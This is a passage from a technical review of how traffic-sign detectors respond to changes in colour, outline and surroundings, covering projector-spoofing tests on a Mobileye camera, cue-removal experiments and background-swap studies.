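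The same study suggests that an outline-based detector is not automatically robust to changes in lighting. When the team stopped matching the brightness of each template to the picture behind it, the German score fell from 91.75% to 22.86%. The templates still had the right shapes and digits, so the detector evidently needed examples of signs in different light before it could use those shapes on real roads.

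### The missing counterexamples

The noise backgrounds did worst mainly because they led to more false alarms. Tabelini and colleagues suggest that a network trained on noise learns what signs look like but not what ordinary background looks like. Their earlier detector had a narrower version of this problem, with about 51% of its false alarms coming from other objects on the road, including rear-view mirrors, headlights and signs of other kinds. Tabelini Torres and colleagues think the detector had little chance to learn to reject such objects because they are scarce in everyday photographs.

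The same reasoning applies to an advertisement that shows a speed-limit sign. Most detector training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so training on a poster of a 30 sign would push the detector to reject such posters if the annotator left it unlabelled, and to detect them if the annotator drew a box around it. Either way, one poster among 100,000 pictures hardly changes the average loss. Photographs of real streets contain few such posters, and probably fewer still that differ from a genuine sign only in their surroundings.

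Nassi's group at Ben-Gurion University has generalised this by describing object detectors as "feature matchers". A phantom matches the geometry, edges, outline and colours of a real object, and the training set has no phantoms labelled as phantoms, so the detector identifies it as that object. On this account, a detector trained on labelled pictures learns to spot objects as a driver does, but not to judge when an object makes no sense where it is. In one of the group's examples, a Faster R-CNN detector identifies people in advertisements as pedestrians.

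The account explains insensitivity to context fairly well, but insensitivity to colour less well. If detectors match colours along with outlines, a miscoloured sign should match badly, yet the Mobileye device accepted miscoloured projections. Some other cause must also be involved, such as a camera that loses the colour or training that makes colour an unreliable cue.

The term "feature matcher" also doesn't specify which features a detector can match. A post under a disc is a feature too, and a network could learn to require it. The group's defence includes a small network that learns to judge a sign's surroundings with the sign masked out, so ordinary road pictures do contain useful information about surroundings. More precisely, then, detectors neglect this information because standard training does not reward them for using it. Car makers can collect far more pictures than a university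 can, including pictures of false signs, and they may have done so since the group's tests.

### Shape, texture and digits

The claim that sign detectors go by shape seems to conflict with a well-known finding about image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and convolutional networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time, while the network ResNet-50 gave it only 22.1% of the time and typically called the cat an elephant.

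Detectors often start from a network trained on ImageNet, as both Brazilian detectors did. If the network's bias towards texture carried over, a sign detector might rely on surface pattern and make little use of the outline.

Burgert and colleagues argued in 2025 that the experiment had exaggerated the role of texture. The elephant skin included colour and fragments of shape, and it covered the background as well as the cat, so the texture took up more area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

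Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 3 by 3 grid, which breaks up the overall outline but leaves fairly large parts intact, a standard ResNet-50 retained 83% of its normal accuracy. With a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up the parts as well, it retained only 28%, while people retained 76%. When they smoothed away the texture instead, the network retained 80%. The team concluded that these networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts. Jiang and colleagues' objection that shuffling and smoothing destroy different amounts of information applies to this comparison.

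Both teams found that the features a network relies on depend heavily on its training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time, with no change to its architecture. Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on medical and satellite images as well. Most of the medical models lost a lot of accuracy without colour, and the satellite models depended strongly on texture. Convolutional networks therefore learn to use or ignore colour depending on whether it helps to separate the classes in the training set.

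Neither team tested a collection of road signs, and the dispute over shape and texture has limited relevance to them because a sign is a flat panel with large areas of plain paint and little texture. Researchers use "shape" for two cues in a sign, the outline and the symbol or digits inside it. In the shuffling experiment's terms, the outline is global shape and the digits are local shape. A network that depends on local shape might accept a number with a few pieces of curved border as a sign, even without a complete circle.

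"Shape reliance" is therefore shorthand for reliance on outline and digits, and the balance between the two must differ from sign to sign. Every European speed limit sign has the same round outline, so a detector can identify the limit only from the digits. A red octagon is nearly enough to identify a stop sign, even if the word is illegible. Ma and colleagues concluded from their tests on stop signs that the models relied more on outline and colour, while people relied most on the word. A detector may therefore ignore colour when reading speed limits but depend on it when looking for stop signs.

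## Tests of sensitivity to colour

The main evidence on colour in a commercial sign reader comes from tests of one device, the Mobileye 630, by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University. They used speed limit signs, first posted the trials in 2019 as *MobilBye*, and presented them at a vehicle-security workshop in 2021 as *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*. Academic groups have tested research models in more ways, but their results seem to conflict. Some networks read signs almost as well in grey as in colour, while one detector found no signs at all once colour was removed.

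### Speed limits on a screen

The Ben-Gurion team put a portable projector on a tripod about 2.5 metres from a white screen and projected a speed limit sign onto the middle of the screen. They drove a Renault Captur fitted with the Mobileye 630 PRO in a straight line at about 25 km/h and noted what the device displayed.

The researchers first projected the sign in its true colours to check that the device recognised it, then projected the same sign in false colours. The device recognised every miscoloured sign, including one in black and white.

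By contrast, the device detected none of the seven changed outlines the team tried: a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow and a random polygon. Rectangular speed-limit signs are normal in the United States, so the device was presumably set up for countries with round signs.

They also projected signs of five different sizes. The device detected nothing smaller than 16 cm across, and it detected the larger signs at distances between 5 and 16 metres. At least in these trials, it did not check physical size, since it accepted signs far below the 60 cm minimum for a genuine limit sign outside towns. Size is hard to judge from a single image, because a 16 cm disc about 11 metres away takes up about as much of the picture as a 60 cm disc at 40 metres.

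### Limits that no road has

The team then kept the round outline and changed the number, mostly to values that no road authority uses. Nassi and colleagues list 21 numbers and what the display showed for each:

| Number projected | Number displayed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 and 190 | 110 |
| 0 to 4, 6 to 9, 27, 43, 150, 160, 170 and 200 | Nothing |

According to the paper's text, the device classifies incorrect limits as similar signs rather than ignoring them. But it did this with only five of the 21 numbers. It ignored 15 and read one, the number 5, correctly.

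These results also qualify the team's conclusion that the device considers only a sign's shape. The device did not recognise most of the 21 signs, although all of them had the right outline. The conclusion still holds if "shape" includes the shapes of the digits, but it is then a weaker claim, and the device will usually not recognise a round object with an arbitrary number on it.

The device read 69 as 60, although 69 is closer to 70, so it was matching the look of the digits and not their value. A detector with a fixed list of limits would behave like this if 69 looked enough like 60 to pass the threshold and 43 did not look enough like any limit on the list. The paper doesn't give the device's list, so it is unclear whether it included 40. It is also unclear why the device read 180 as 110 but reported nothing for 170.

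The digit trials help to interpret the colour result. The device was fairly strict about outline and digits but still accepted the wrong colours, which suggests that it was insensitive to colour in particular and did not simply accept every round object.

### Missing counts

It is unclear how often the device accepted a miscoloured sign, because Nassi and colleagues do not report how many drives they made to test colour. For their trials of ambient light, they report 20 drives for each hour of the day. They write that they could see the result for colour "quite quickly", which suggests that they made few drives.

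The number matters even when every drive succeeds. Suppose the device accepts a miscoloured sign with probability p on each drive, independently. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ, and the lowest p that a 95% confidence bound allows is the solution of

pⁿ = 0.05

After three successful drives, p could be as low as 0.37, and after 20 it could be as low as about 0.86. An attacker might be happy with either figure, but if p were 0.37, wrong colours would make the detector miss most signs.

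The outline tests have the same gap. If the team drove at each of the seven shapes once, and the device was equally likely to accept any wrong outline, that probability could still be as high as 35%.

The papers also leave out the distance at which the device detected each miscoloured sign. Nassi and colleagues describe the colour trials again in *bAdvertisement*, giving the same car, speed and projector distance. They show three signs in true colours and three in modified colours, and again give no counts.

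A projected sign is also an unusual test of colour because it supplies its own light, so it doesn't fade at dusk as paint does. The ambient-light trials support this, since the projections worked best in the evening and at night. The drives therefore did not cover worn signs in poor light.

These results all come from a single level 0 model, which the team had tested by 2019. Applying them to later Mobileye systems or another company's cameras is guesswork.

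### One grey sign

*bAdvertisement* makes the broader claim that many state-of-the-art object detectors ignore colour. Its only evidence from research models is a figure in which a Faster R-CNN detector recognises a grey sign. Nassi and colleagues made the sign by lowering the green value of a grey background.

Taking green away from grey gave the sign a faint purple tint and also made it darker. With the brightness weights that Karanam gives for converting colour to grey, lowering green by 20 levels lowers brightness by about 12. So the detector could have found the sign from a slight difference in brightness, the purple tint, or both.

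A single picture shows that this detector can report a sign that lacks the usual colours, but not how often it does so. The paper gives no success rate, no number of attempts, and no comparison with the same sign in its proper colours. Even a detector that relied heavily on colour would probably accept an odd-coloured sign now and then.

### Taking cues away from a stop sign

A feature-removal test takes away one cue at a time and counts how often machines and people still recognise the sign. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) ran this test using text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. They removed the usual colour by asking for a "blue stop sign", the outline by asking for a "square stop sign", the text by asking for a stop sign with "hello" on it, and the pattern by asking for one with checkerboard paint. A final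 description changed all four features.

DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF each generated 50 pictures for every combination. Five detectors, all trained on COCO photographs to recognise stop signs, then processed the pictures. A detection counted if its score reached 0.5.

The people were 82 volunteers recruited online, who saw three DeepFloyd pictures for each description. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detectors reported a stop sign, averaged over the five, and the percentage of "yes" answers from people:

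| Cue changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF | People (DeepFloyd IF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 74 | 98 | 56 |
| Shape | 86 | 37 | 66 | 19 |
| Colour | 87 | 67 | 88 | 11 |
| Text | 82 | 68 | 88 | 7 |
| Pattern | 51 | 68 | 82 | 25 |
| All four | 6 | 28 | 32 | 8 |

Changing the colour lowered the detectors' scores by between 7 and 10 percentage points with all three image generators. Changing the shape lowered them by 9 points with DALL-E 2 but by more than 30 with the other two. These detectors therefore did use colour, though most could work without it.

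The effect of colour varied widely between models. When the sign turned blue, YOLOv5 lost 28 percentage points on the DALL-E 2 pictures, falling from 76% to 48%, and 30 points on the DeepFloyd pictures. YOLOv3 lost 2 points on the DALL-E 2 pictures and none on the DeepFloyd pictures. Both had trained on the same collection of photographs, so the training pictures alone do not determine how much a detector relies on colour. Newer versions do not clearly rely on colour more than older ones either. In the supplement, Sato and colleagues found that YOLOv8 generally reported more of the altered stop signs than YOLOv5 did.

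In the supplement's tests on other objects, changing the colour of fire hydrants left the average detection rate at just under 90%, while changing the colour of horses cut it from 82% to 54%. Hydrants come in many colours and horses in only a few, which fits the idea that detectors learn to tolerate colour changes in objects they have seen in many colours. Stop signs don't fit this idea, because they are nearly always red and yet the detectors tolerated blue ones much better than oddly coloured horses. The octagon and lettering are probably enough for the detectors to recognise a stop sign without the red.

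The human results need more careful interpretation than the detector results. People answered "yes" for only 65% of photographs of genuine stop signs, which is surprisingly low for adults living in the United States. The wording may explain this. According to Ma and colleagues, who reused the question, it was whether the picture contained a "real" stop sign. Somebody shown a blue octagon with STOP on it could know what it depicted and still answer no. The gap between 88% for detectors and 11% for people therefore reflects both whether people recognised a stop sign and whether they thought it was real.

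The pictures shown to people also came from a pool that had already fooled at least one detector, and nobody checked every picture in the larger collection. A generator prompted for a blue stop sign can produce a red one against a blue sky. Generated pictures may also contain traces that people do not notice but that lead detectors to report a stop sign. If so, some of the detections with all four cues changed were not caused by outline, colour, text or pattern.

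### A second removal test, with three pictures per prompt

Ma and colleagues ran a similar test two years later as part of their work on DiffSign, a method for generating pictures that detectors identify as signs. They removed shape, colour, text or pattern from the description of a stop sign and made three pictures for each version. Unlike the earlier team, they checked each picture by hand to confirm that only the intended cue was missing. They placed the pictures on varied backgrounds and recorded how often a detector reported a stop sign. They also asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign.

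| Cue removed | Detector reports a stop sign (%) | People recognise a stop sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62 | 35 |
| Colour | 69 | 28 |
| Text | 82 | 19 |
| Pattern | 71 | 37 |
| All four | 54 | 16 |

The table has no row for a picture with every cue present, so it doesn't directly show how much removing a cue lowers the score. The nearest substitute is the paper's main result for stop signs, an average of 82.7% over eight detectors and 82.2% on YOLOv5. Removing colour lowers the score by 13 points from a baseline of about 82%, and removing shape lowers it by 20.

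The paper states that removing shape and colour "significantly increases" the success rate, to 62% and 69%, but these are the two lowest rates for a single cue, and both are below the main result. "Increases" is probably a slip for "decreases", because the paper's conclusion that detectors rely more on shape and colour than on text makes sense only if the rates fell.

The 82% baseline may be too low. DiffSign's standard pictures are supposed to leave out the word STOP, since a legible word would reveal the trick. This makes them similar to the pictures in the row with the text removed, which also has a score of 82%. A picture with all four cues might score higher, in which case removing any cue, including text, lowers the score more than it appears to.

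Three pictures per version is also very few. If the detection rates of individual pictures vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of three has a standard error of about 12 points. On that assumption, the two-point difference between colour and pattern is not meaningful, and the 13-point drop from removing colour could be mostly chance. Placing the same three pictures on a thousand backgrounds doesn't help much, because there are still only three pictures.

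The method also adjusted each picture to make a detector report a stop sign, so it could strengthen something else to compensate for the missing red. Without that adjustment, the success rate for stop signs in a separate trial was 0.9%. The 69% therefore measures how well an attacker can work around a missing colour, not how often a detector would accept an ordinary stop sign painted blue.

Both studies found that losing the usual colour lowers detection by a moderate amount, and that losing the outline tends to lower it more. The study by Sato and colleagues used more pictures, so its figure of 7 to 10 points is the better estimate, at least for generated pictures of stop signs.

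### Draining the colour from real scenes

Tests on real photographs avoid the problems of generated ones. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) took video from Belgian roads and removed its colour in five steps, leaving the outlines and figures mostly intact. They tested the two best systems from an earlier competition, each of which used one neural network to find signs and another to identify them.

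The first system found 29% of the signs in the original video and none in the version without colour. The second system's scores changed by no more than 10% of their original values, and the share of its detections that were correct rose from 65% to 67%. The researchers concluded that only the first system relied heavily on colour.

That reading is reasonable, with two reservations. The second system found only 7% of the signs to begin with, presumably the large, clear ones for which colour is least likely to matter. The first system began by estimating what was wrong with the picture and then tried to correct it, so a bad estimate could have ruined the later steps. It also found no signs in simulated rain, which doesn't remove colour, so its collapse may be partly due to a fault in the correction.

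Classifiers that receive cropped signs show a smaller effect. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained several simple classifiers on 7,292 normal crops and tested them on 3,334 crops at each level of colour loss. The most severe loss lowered accuracy by at least 10% for the classifiers that used colour values, while accuracy stayed about the same for those that used only brightness.

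Classifiers that used the directions of edges also lost at least 10%, which is more surprising because edge directions do not describe colour. A likely reason is that some edges separate colours of similar brightness. The 14 sign types included "no parking", which in Belgium is a red ring and bar on blue. Without colour, the red and blue can become similar dark greys, so the edge between them nearly disappears. The edges on a speed limit sign are more likely to stay visible because its dark red ring is on a light panel.

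The brightness-only methods held steady because they did not use colour, but their accuracy was mostly lower. On the same collection of crops, *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets* (2019) reports that they were less accurate than all the other methods until the colour loss became severe. A method that used colour images but kept only edge filters did better, with high accuracy at every level of colour loss.

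More recent work on hand-designed features gives a similar result. In *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025), a classifier based on edge directions reached about 88% accuracy when it took its edges from the image's hue, the least useful preprocessing step tried, and over 91% with the best one. The study compares only ways of preparing an image, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a sign in the wrong hue.

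### Negatives

A classifier trained without colour can recognise road signs almost as well as one trained with it. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained one network on the German sign collection in colour and another of the same design on a greyscale version. The greyscale network's accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower.

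They then tested both networks on negatives. If each pixel value x lies between 0 and 1, the negative is

x* = 1 − x

so white becomes black and red becomes a light blue-green. Ten people classified samples of the same four kinds, with a picture of each class in front of them. The figures are percentages correct:

| | Normal images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Network, colour | 98.54 | 12.66 |
| Network, grey | 98.12 | 12.29 |
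| People, colour | 98.48 | 97.31 |
| People, grey | 98.00 | 96.41 |

The networks did better than the 3.76% that random guessing would give, but not by much. People hardly noticed the difference.

The grey network, which received no colour information, failed on negatives as badly as the colour network. The damage must therefore come from reversing light and dark, and the strange hues of the colour negatives seem to have added little. A network that identified shapes as a person does would have recognised these signs, because every outline and digit was still in place, so these networks had learned something narrower, such as dark figures on a light background.

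This goes a long way towards reconciling the results. A change of colour can alter the hue, the brightness, or both, and the brightness pattern seems to be what many networks need. Take a white panel with a value of 220 in each channel and some plausible border colours, and convert them to grey with Karanam's weights:

| Border | Border brightness | Panel brightness | Border compared with panel |
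|---|---|---|---|
| Red (genuine) | 74 | 220 | 146 darker |
| Blue | 40 | 220 | 180 darker |
| Green | 126 | 220 | 94 darker |
| Yellow | 180 | 220 | 40 darker |
| Red, in negative | 181 | 35 | 146 lighter |

The colour values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. For a detector that used only brightness, a blue border would be even clearer than the genuine red one. The detector should still recognise a sign with a green border but might well miss one with a yellow border. The change that made both networks fail was the negative, which keeps the full contrast but reverses it.

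The Mobileye result fits this account. A black-and-white speed limit sign still has a dark ring and dark digits on a light panel, so the device would accept it. The papers don't describe a trial with a pale yellow border or with white digits on black, and the device could have rejected either. "Not sensitive to colour" may mean only that the device accepted colour schemes with the usual arrangement of light and dark.

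The account doesn't explain why YOLOv5 missed many more blue stop signs than red ones, since a blue stop sign also has white letters on a darker background. Some detectors evidently use hue, and the Belgian system that found nothing in grey may have been an extreme case.

Whether a network can read reversed signs also depends on its training. When Hosseini's team added negatives to the training set, accuracy on negatives rose. Training on pictures of everyday objects, in which a bird or a car may be almost any colour, gave some protection even without negatives. A network of the same design trained on such pictures kept 46% accuracy on negatives, against 83% on normal pictures. According to the team, the sign network has more trouble because the pictures within each sign class are too alike for it to learn what can vary. Electronic speed-limit signs show light digits on a dark panel, so a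 detector trained only on printed signs might have trouble with them even though they are legal signs.

### Shifted hues

The most direct test of sensitivity to hue rotates every colour in an image by the same angle around the colour circle and changes nothing else. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applies this test to nine models trained on ImageNet, in steps of 36 degrees, and records the accuracy at each angle. It then runs a separate test on greyscale images. Rotating the colours of a speed limit sign by 120 degrees would turn the red border green but leave the white panel and black digits unchanged, because white and black have no hue.

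With a full curve of this kind for a sign detector, researchers could answer much of what the projector trials left open, but few such curves seem to have been published. Most of the sign studies remove colour altogether or replace red with one other colour. Anyone running the test would also have to correct for brightness, since the green border in the example above is 52 levels lighter than the red one.

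House numbers resemble speed-limit signs in that both show digits on a plain background. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) inverted the hues in a large set of photographed house numbers. Ordinary classifiers still performed well, and better than a method designed to handle such changes. House numbers already come in many colours, so the inverted pictures were not unusual. Road signs vary less in colour, so training on them does less to make a network insensitive to hue.

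### Coloured light

Coloured light differs from coloured paint because it changes the whole scene, including the white parts of the sign. That gives software a way to correct for it. *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025) describes a sign classifier that first divides out the overall brightness:

r = R / (R + G + B), g = G / (R + G + B)

A red border with RGB values of 180, 40 and 40 has a red share, r, of 0.69. A shadow that halves its brightness leaves r unchanged. A street lamp that leaves red unchanged but cuts green to 70% and blue to 30% changes the border's values to 180, 28 and 12, raising r to 0.82. The same lamp changes a white panel from 200, 200 and 200 to 200, 140 and 60. Since the panel should be grey or white, the software can rescale the channels until it is, which also restores the border's original values.

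The correction is less reliable for nearly grey pixels, because a little camera noise can shift their r and g values a long way. The network therefore also estimates how reliable each colour measurement is. The correction also fails under a lamp that emits almost no blue, because the blue channel then has almost no signal to rescale.

Poor light also weakens the other cues. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on stop signs, mainly in a driving simulator. Dim conditions such as fog and a low sun reduced performance most, and performance also fell with distance. The researchers did not test the effect of the sign's colour separately, but a small contribution from colour is most likely to matter in these conditions.

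Training a model to disregard the colour of the light can make it worse at telling objects apart by colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot arm had to pick the right object when the choice was between red and pink. It succeeded in 65% of trials under normal light and 20% under coloured light chosen to confuse it. Varying the colours at random in training lowered success under normal light to 50%, and in three-quarters of the failures the robot took the object of the wrong colour. A more careful training method raised success to 82.5% under normal light and 72.5% under the coloured light.

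The experiment had only 40 trials, and a robot choosing between two objects is quite different from a camera reading signs. But a sign-detection team could easily adopt the same simple remedy to cope with sunsets and street lamps. If it worked in the same way, the detector would read genuine speed-limit signs more reliably under an orange lamp but would be less likely to detect that a border was never red.

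## Tests of sensitivity to surroundings

Drivers use a road sign's surroundings to judge its support (what holds the sign up), its placement (whether a sign would plausibly stand there) and its applicability (whether it applies to their own car and lane). A sign can pass one of these checks and fail another:

| Sign | Normal support | Plausible placement | Applies to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a roadside post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
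| Limit nailed to a roadside tree | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Speed sticker on the lorry ahead | No | No | No |
| Stop sign in the hand of a school crossing patrol | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit for the exit lane, seen from the main road | Yes | Yes | No |

A detector that rejected every sign without a post would miss the sign held by a crossing patrol. A speed-limit sign for an exit lane is genuine, so the detector should report it. A later part of the driver-assistance system must then determine that the limit applies to another lane. If a car slows down for an exit limit, its detector may still have worked correctly.

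### Road signs on a tree

*bAdvertisement* seems to contain the only published test of whether a commercial sign reader uses context. Nassi and colleagues used the same car, speed and projector distance as in their colour trials, but projected the road signs onto the leaves of a tree instead of a screen. The Mobileye 630 PRO identified the projections as real signs, and the researchers concluded that it does not use context.

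The result is better evidence about the effect of a sign's support than about the effect of its placement. The sign had no post or panel, and the leaves, which hang at different angles and depths, presumably broke up the ring and the digits a little. But trees often grow beside roads, roughly where a sign would stand.

The colour trials provide some further evidence on whether a sign's support matters, although the team did not present them that way. Every sign in those trials was projected onto a white screen with no post, and the device still recognised it. However, a flat, upright screen looks more like a sign panel than a tree does.

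As with colour, the paper doesn't report how many times the team drove at the tree. It also doesn't give the time of day, which matters because projections show up best in the dark, when a camera records little of the tree around them. A genuine sign lit by headlights also looks like a bright disc in a dark picture. If the team drove after sunset, the device may have had hardly any information about the surroundings.

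As with colour, a graded test would be more informative. It would show the same printed sign in daylight on a post, a tree, a wall and the back of a van, and record the distance at which the device first reports it.

### People in advertisements

The paper's evidence on how research models handle context consists of two pictures. In one, a ResNet detector marks a person in a bus advertisement as a real person, and in the other, an R-CNN detector marks people on a billboard as pedestrians. Because these examples were chosen, they show that detectors can make this mistake but not how often they do.

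Whether these are detector errors is also debatable. If annotators drew "person" boxes around people on posters in the training pictures, the detector was trained to label them that way. In that case, the mistake occurs later, when a car treats everything with that label as somebody who might step into the road.

Nassi and colleagues point out that mistaking a picture of a person on a bus for a real person would make little difference, because the car has to slow down for the bus anyway. Mistaking a speed limit on a bus for a real sign does matter, because the car should respond to the bus as an obstacle and disregard the number.

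### Transplanted objects

Much more careful studies of context for everyday objects seem to contradict the tree result. In these studies, changing the surroundings often changes a model's output.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a picture of a living room at many positions. A Faster R-CNN detector missed the elephant at several of them and labelled it a chair at another. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not touch. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector missed a cup or a book, or labelled a chair as a couch.

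They then slid pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels and checked whether the detector still found the original objects. Under a fairly loose standard for a match, the pasted object disturbed the original detections at 20.6% of positions, much of this because it covered an original object. At positions where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5% under the same standard and 22.4% under the strictest, which counts even slight shifts of a box.

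In another example, the background affected how a YOLOv3 detector labelled a partly hidden cat. The detector labelled the cat a zebra, even when the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's box. When they also blanked out the parts of the box that were not cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

Sign detectors work with rectangular boxes. A round sign fills only about 79% of the square around it, so roughly a fifth of the box shows whatever is behind the sign. Even a detector that used only the pixels inside its boxes would therefore receive some background, such as leaves or part of a lorry's door.

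Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested one picture containing a sign with writing on it. They pasted a keyboard in two places, both far from the sign, and Google's image-recognition service read the writing differently each time. This was a preliminary trial with very few pictures. Pasting also leaves sharp edges that real photographs don't have, which the researchers list among several possible causes of the errors.

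### Patches in the corner

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, measured how much distant pixels can influence the YOLOv2 detector. They placed a patch covering less than 6% of each picture in its top-left corner, and used only pictures in which the patch touched no object of the class they were attacking. They optimized the patch to make the detector miss as many of those objects as possible.

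On everyday photographs, the patches lowered the detector's mean average precision from 76.85% to 56.24%. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, average precision fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

In a companion experiment, three ordinary patches (plain white, random noise and one with an out-of-place object) each changed the score by less than half a point. Distant pixels can therefore strongly affect this detector if someone designs them to, but arbitrary changes in the corner of a picture have little effect.

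The team also built versions of the detector that used less context. In one, they shrank the filters in the later layers so that the network could no longer combine information from distant parts of the picture. The patch then had no effect, but the score on normal pictures was only about 60%. Some of that loss probably occurred because smaller filters also reduce what the network can learn about the object itself.

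Another version of YOLOv2 kept the normal filters, but its training penalised any influence from outside an object's box. It scored 76.09% on normal pictures, less than a percentage point below the original, and 64.84% on pictures with the patch. Distant surroundings can affect YOLOv2's output, but it apparently gains very little from them on normal pictures.

### Swapped backgrounds

Studies of image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without having to locate it, have found a larger effect. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Models trained only on the backgrounds correctly classified about 40–50% of normal photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing.

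They then gave each object a new background. Models trained on the full ImageNet collection were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Both sets of pictures had new backgrounds, so any damage from cutting and pasting should largely cancel out in this comparison.

The worst case was far worse than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. An attacker who can choose the surroundings therefore has much more influence than random variation would suggest.

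This reliance on backgrounds depends on training. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, it scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than a normally trained model, though somewhat lower on the original photographs. The Brazilian detectors that learned from signs pasted onto everyday photographs were trained in a similar way, so they probably learned to make little use of the scene.

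More recent models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects on backgrounds that ranged from closely to distantly related. A bird, for example, might appear on the background from a picture of a similar bird or of a television. They tested 35 models of several designs, and accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related to the object, by about 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds.

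The effect also depended on the type of scene. With most backgrounds, accuracy fell as the mismatch increased, but with some it rose. The harmful effect came mainly from natural scenes, while the opposite effect was more common in scenes with a human setting. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. If this difference between scenes extends to streets, being out of place may reduce accuracy less for an object in a street than for one in a forest.

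An object's position can affect detection, as can the type of scene. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a written prompt names, by inserting computer-generated objects into street photographs. Whether the detector missed an object seemed to depend more on its position than on what it was. Even when the inserted object was always a robot, the misses clustered in certain regions, which differed between scenes.

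### How a detector can use surroundings and still accept the tree

Unusual surroundings can lower a clear sign's score without taking it below the threshold, just as a wrong colour can. They are more likely to change the decision for a faint or distant sign. The team at Ben-Gurion University projected their signs from 2.5 metres away, so the signs were probably clear enough for the surroundings not to matter.

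Measurements on classifiers fit this explanation. When Bersch and colleagues replaced the natural background with plain black, plain white or random noise, accuracy fell by only about 12 to 16 points, so the object itself provided most of the evidence.

A tree may also be a fairly normal background for a road sign, since many photographs of roads show signs with leaves behind them. In a camera image, a sign projected onto leaves looks much like a real sign in front of leaves, except that it has no post and lies at the same depth as the tree. A person can tell something is wrong because a sign cannot hang in the leaves without support, but a network that has only learned which patterns occur together may not distinguish the projection from a real sign.

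Bersch and colleagues' results partly support this distinction between visual and human expectations. They measured how related an object and a background were by how similarly image classifiers represent them. When they instead used distances based on language or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, the curves changed shape and no longer declined steadily. Mismatches in appearance seem to be what affects the models, and these are not necessarily the mismatches a person would find absurd. Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly argue that modern detectors mix in features from the whole scene but rarely include explicit reasoning about how objects relate to each other.

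The studies also differ from the tree test in what counts as a correct answer. They count an elephant in a living room as an elephant, so a detector is not penalised for ignoring the room. But a speed limit on a lorry is a false alarm if the car treats it as an instruction. Saha and colleagues made their detector safer by reducing its use of context, but the same change might make a sign detector more likely to accept a limit in the wrong place. To protect a car from both problems, engineers have to stop distant patterns from hiding real objects while still using the surroundings to reject false ones.

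### Measurements on road signs

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put road signs in implausible places and counted how often a detector accepted them. The everyday-object studies are the best available guide to how much context might matter, although the two that swapped backgrounds tested classifiers, not detectors. Researchers have done more work on using context to find signs and to decide which ones apply.

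*Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes an academic system that looked for signs mainly at the sides of the road, where they usually stand, instead of over the whole image. Such a system would probably overlook a sticker on a lorry straight ahead. It would still accept a sign on a roadside tree, and it might miss a genuine sign above the road.

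Other systems have tried to determine whether a sign applies to the car. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) describes one that combined the camera's reading with a digital map and lane-change detection. While the car stayed on the main road, the system accepted only limits without a supplementary plate, such as one indicating an exit lane. Once the car had moved into the exit lane, it accepted any lower limit. In one case the camera and the map both gave the same wrong limit, but the system still arrived at the correct limit of 50. The researchers left for later work the problem of signs that stand between two neighbouring roads.

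Deciding whether a sign applies to the car is still difficult for a company with far more data. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, describe a camera and lidar system from the chipmaker Qualcomm. Its dataset contains 142 million labelled objects from more than 60 countries. After finding a sign, the system uses lane geometry, the distance to the sign and the direction it faces to classify it as relevant or irrelevant to the car. A further classifier checks whether the sign's content applies to the car's path.

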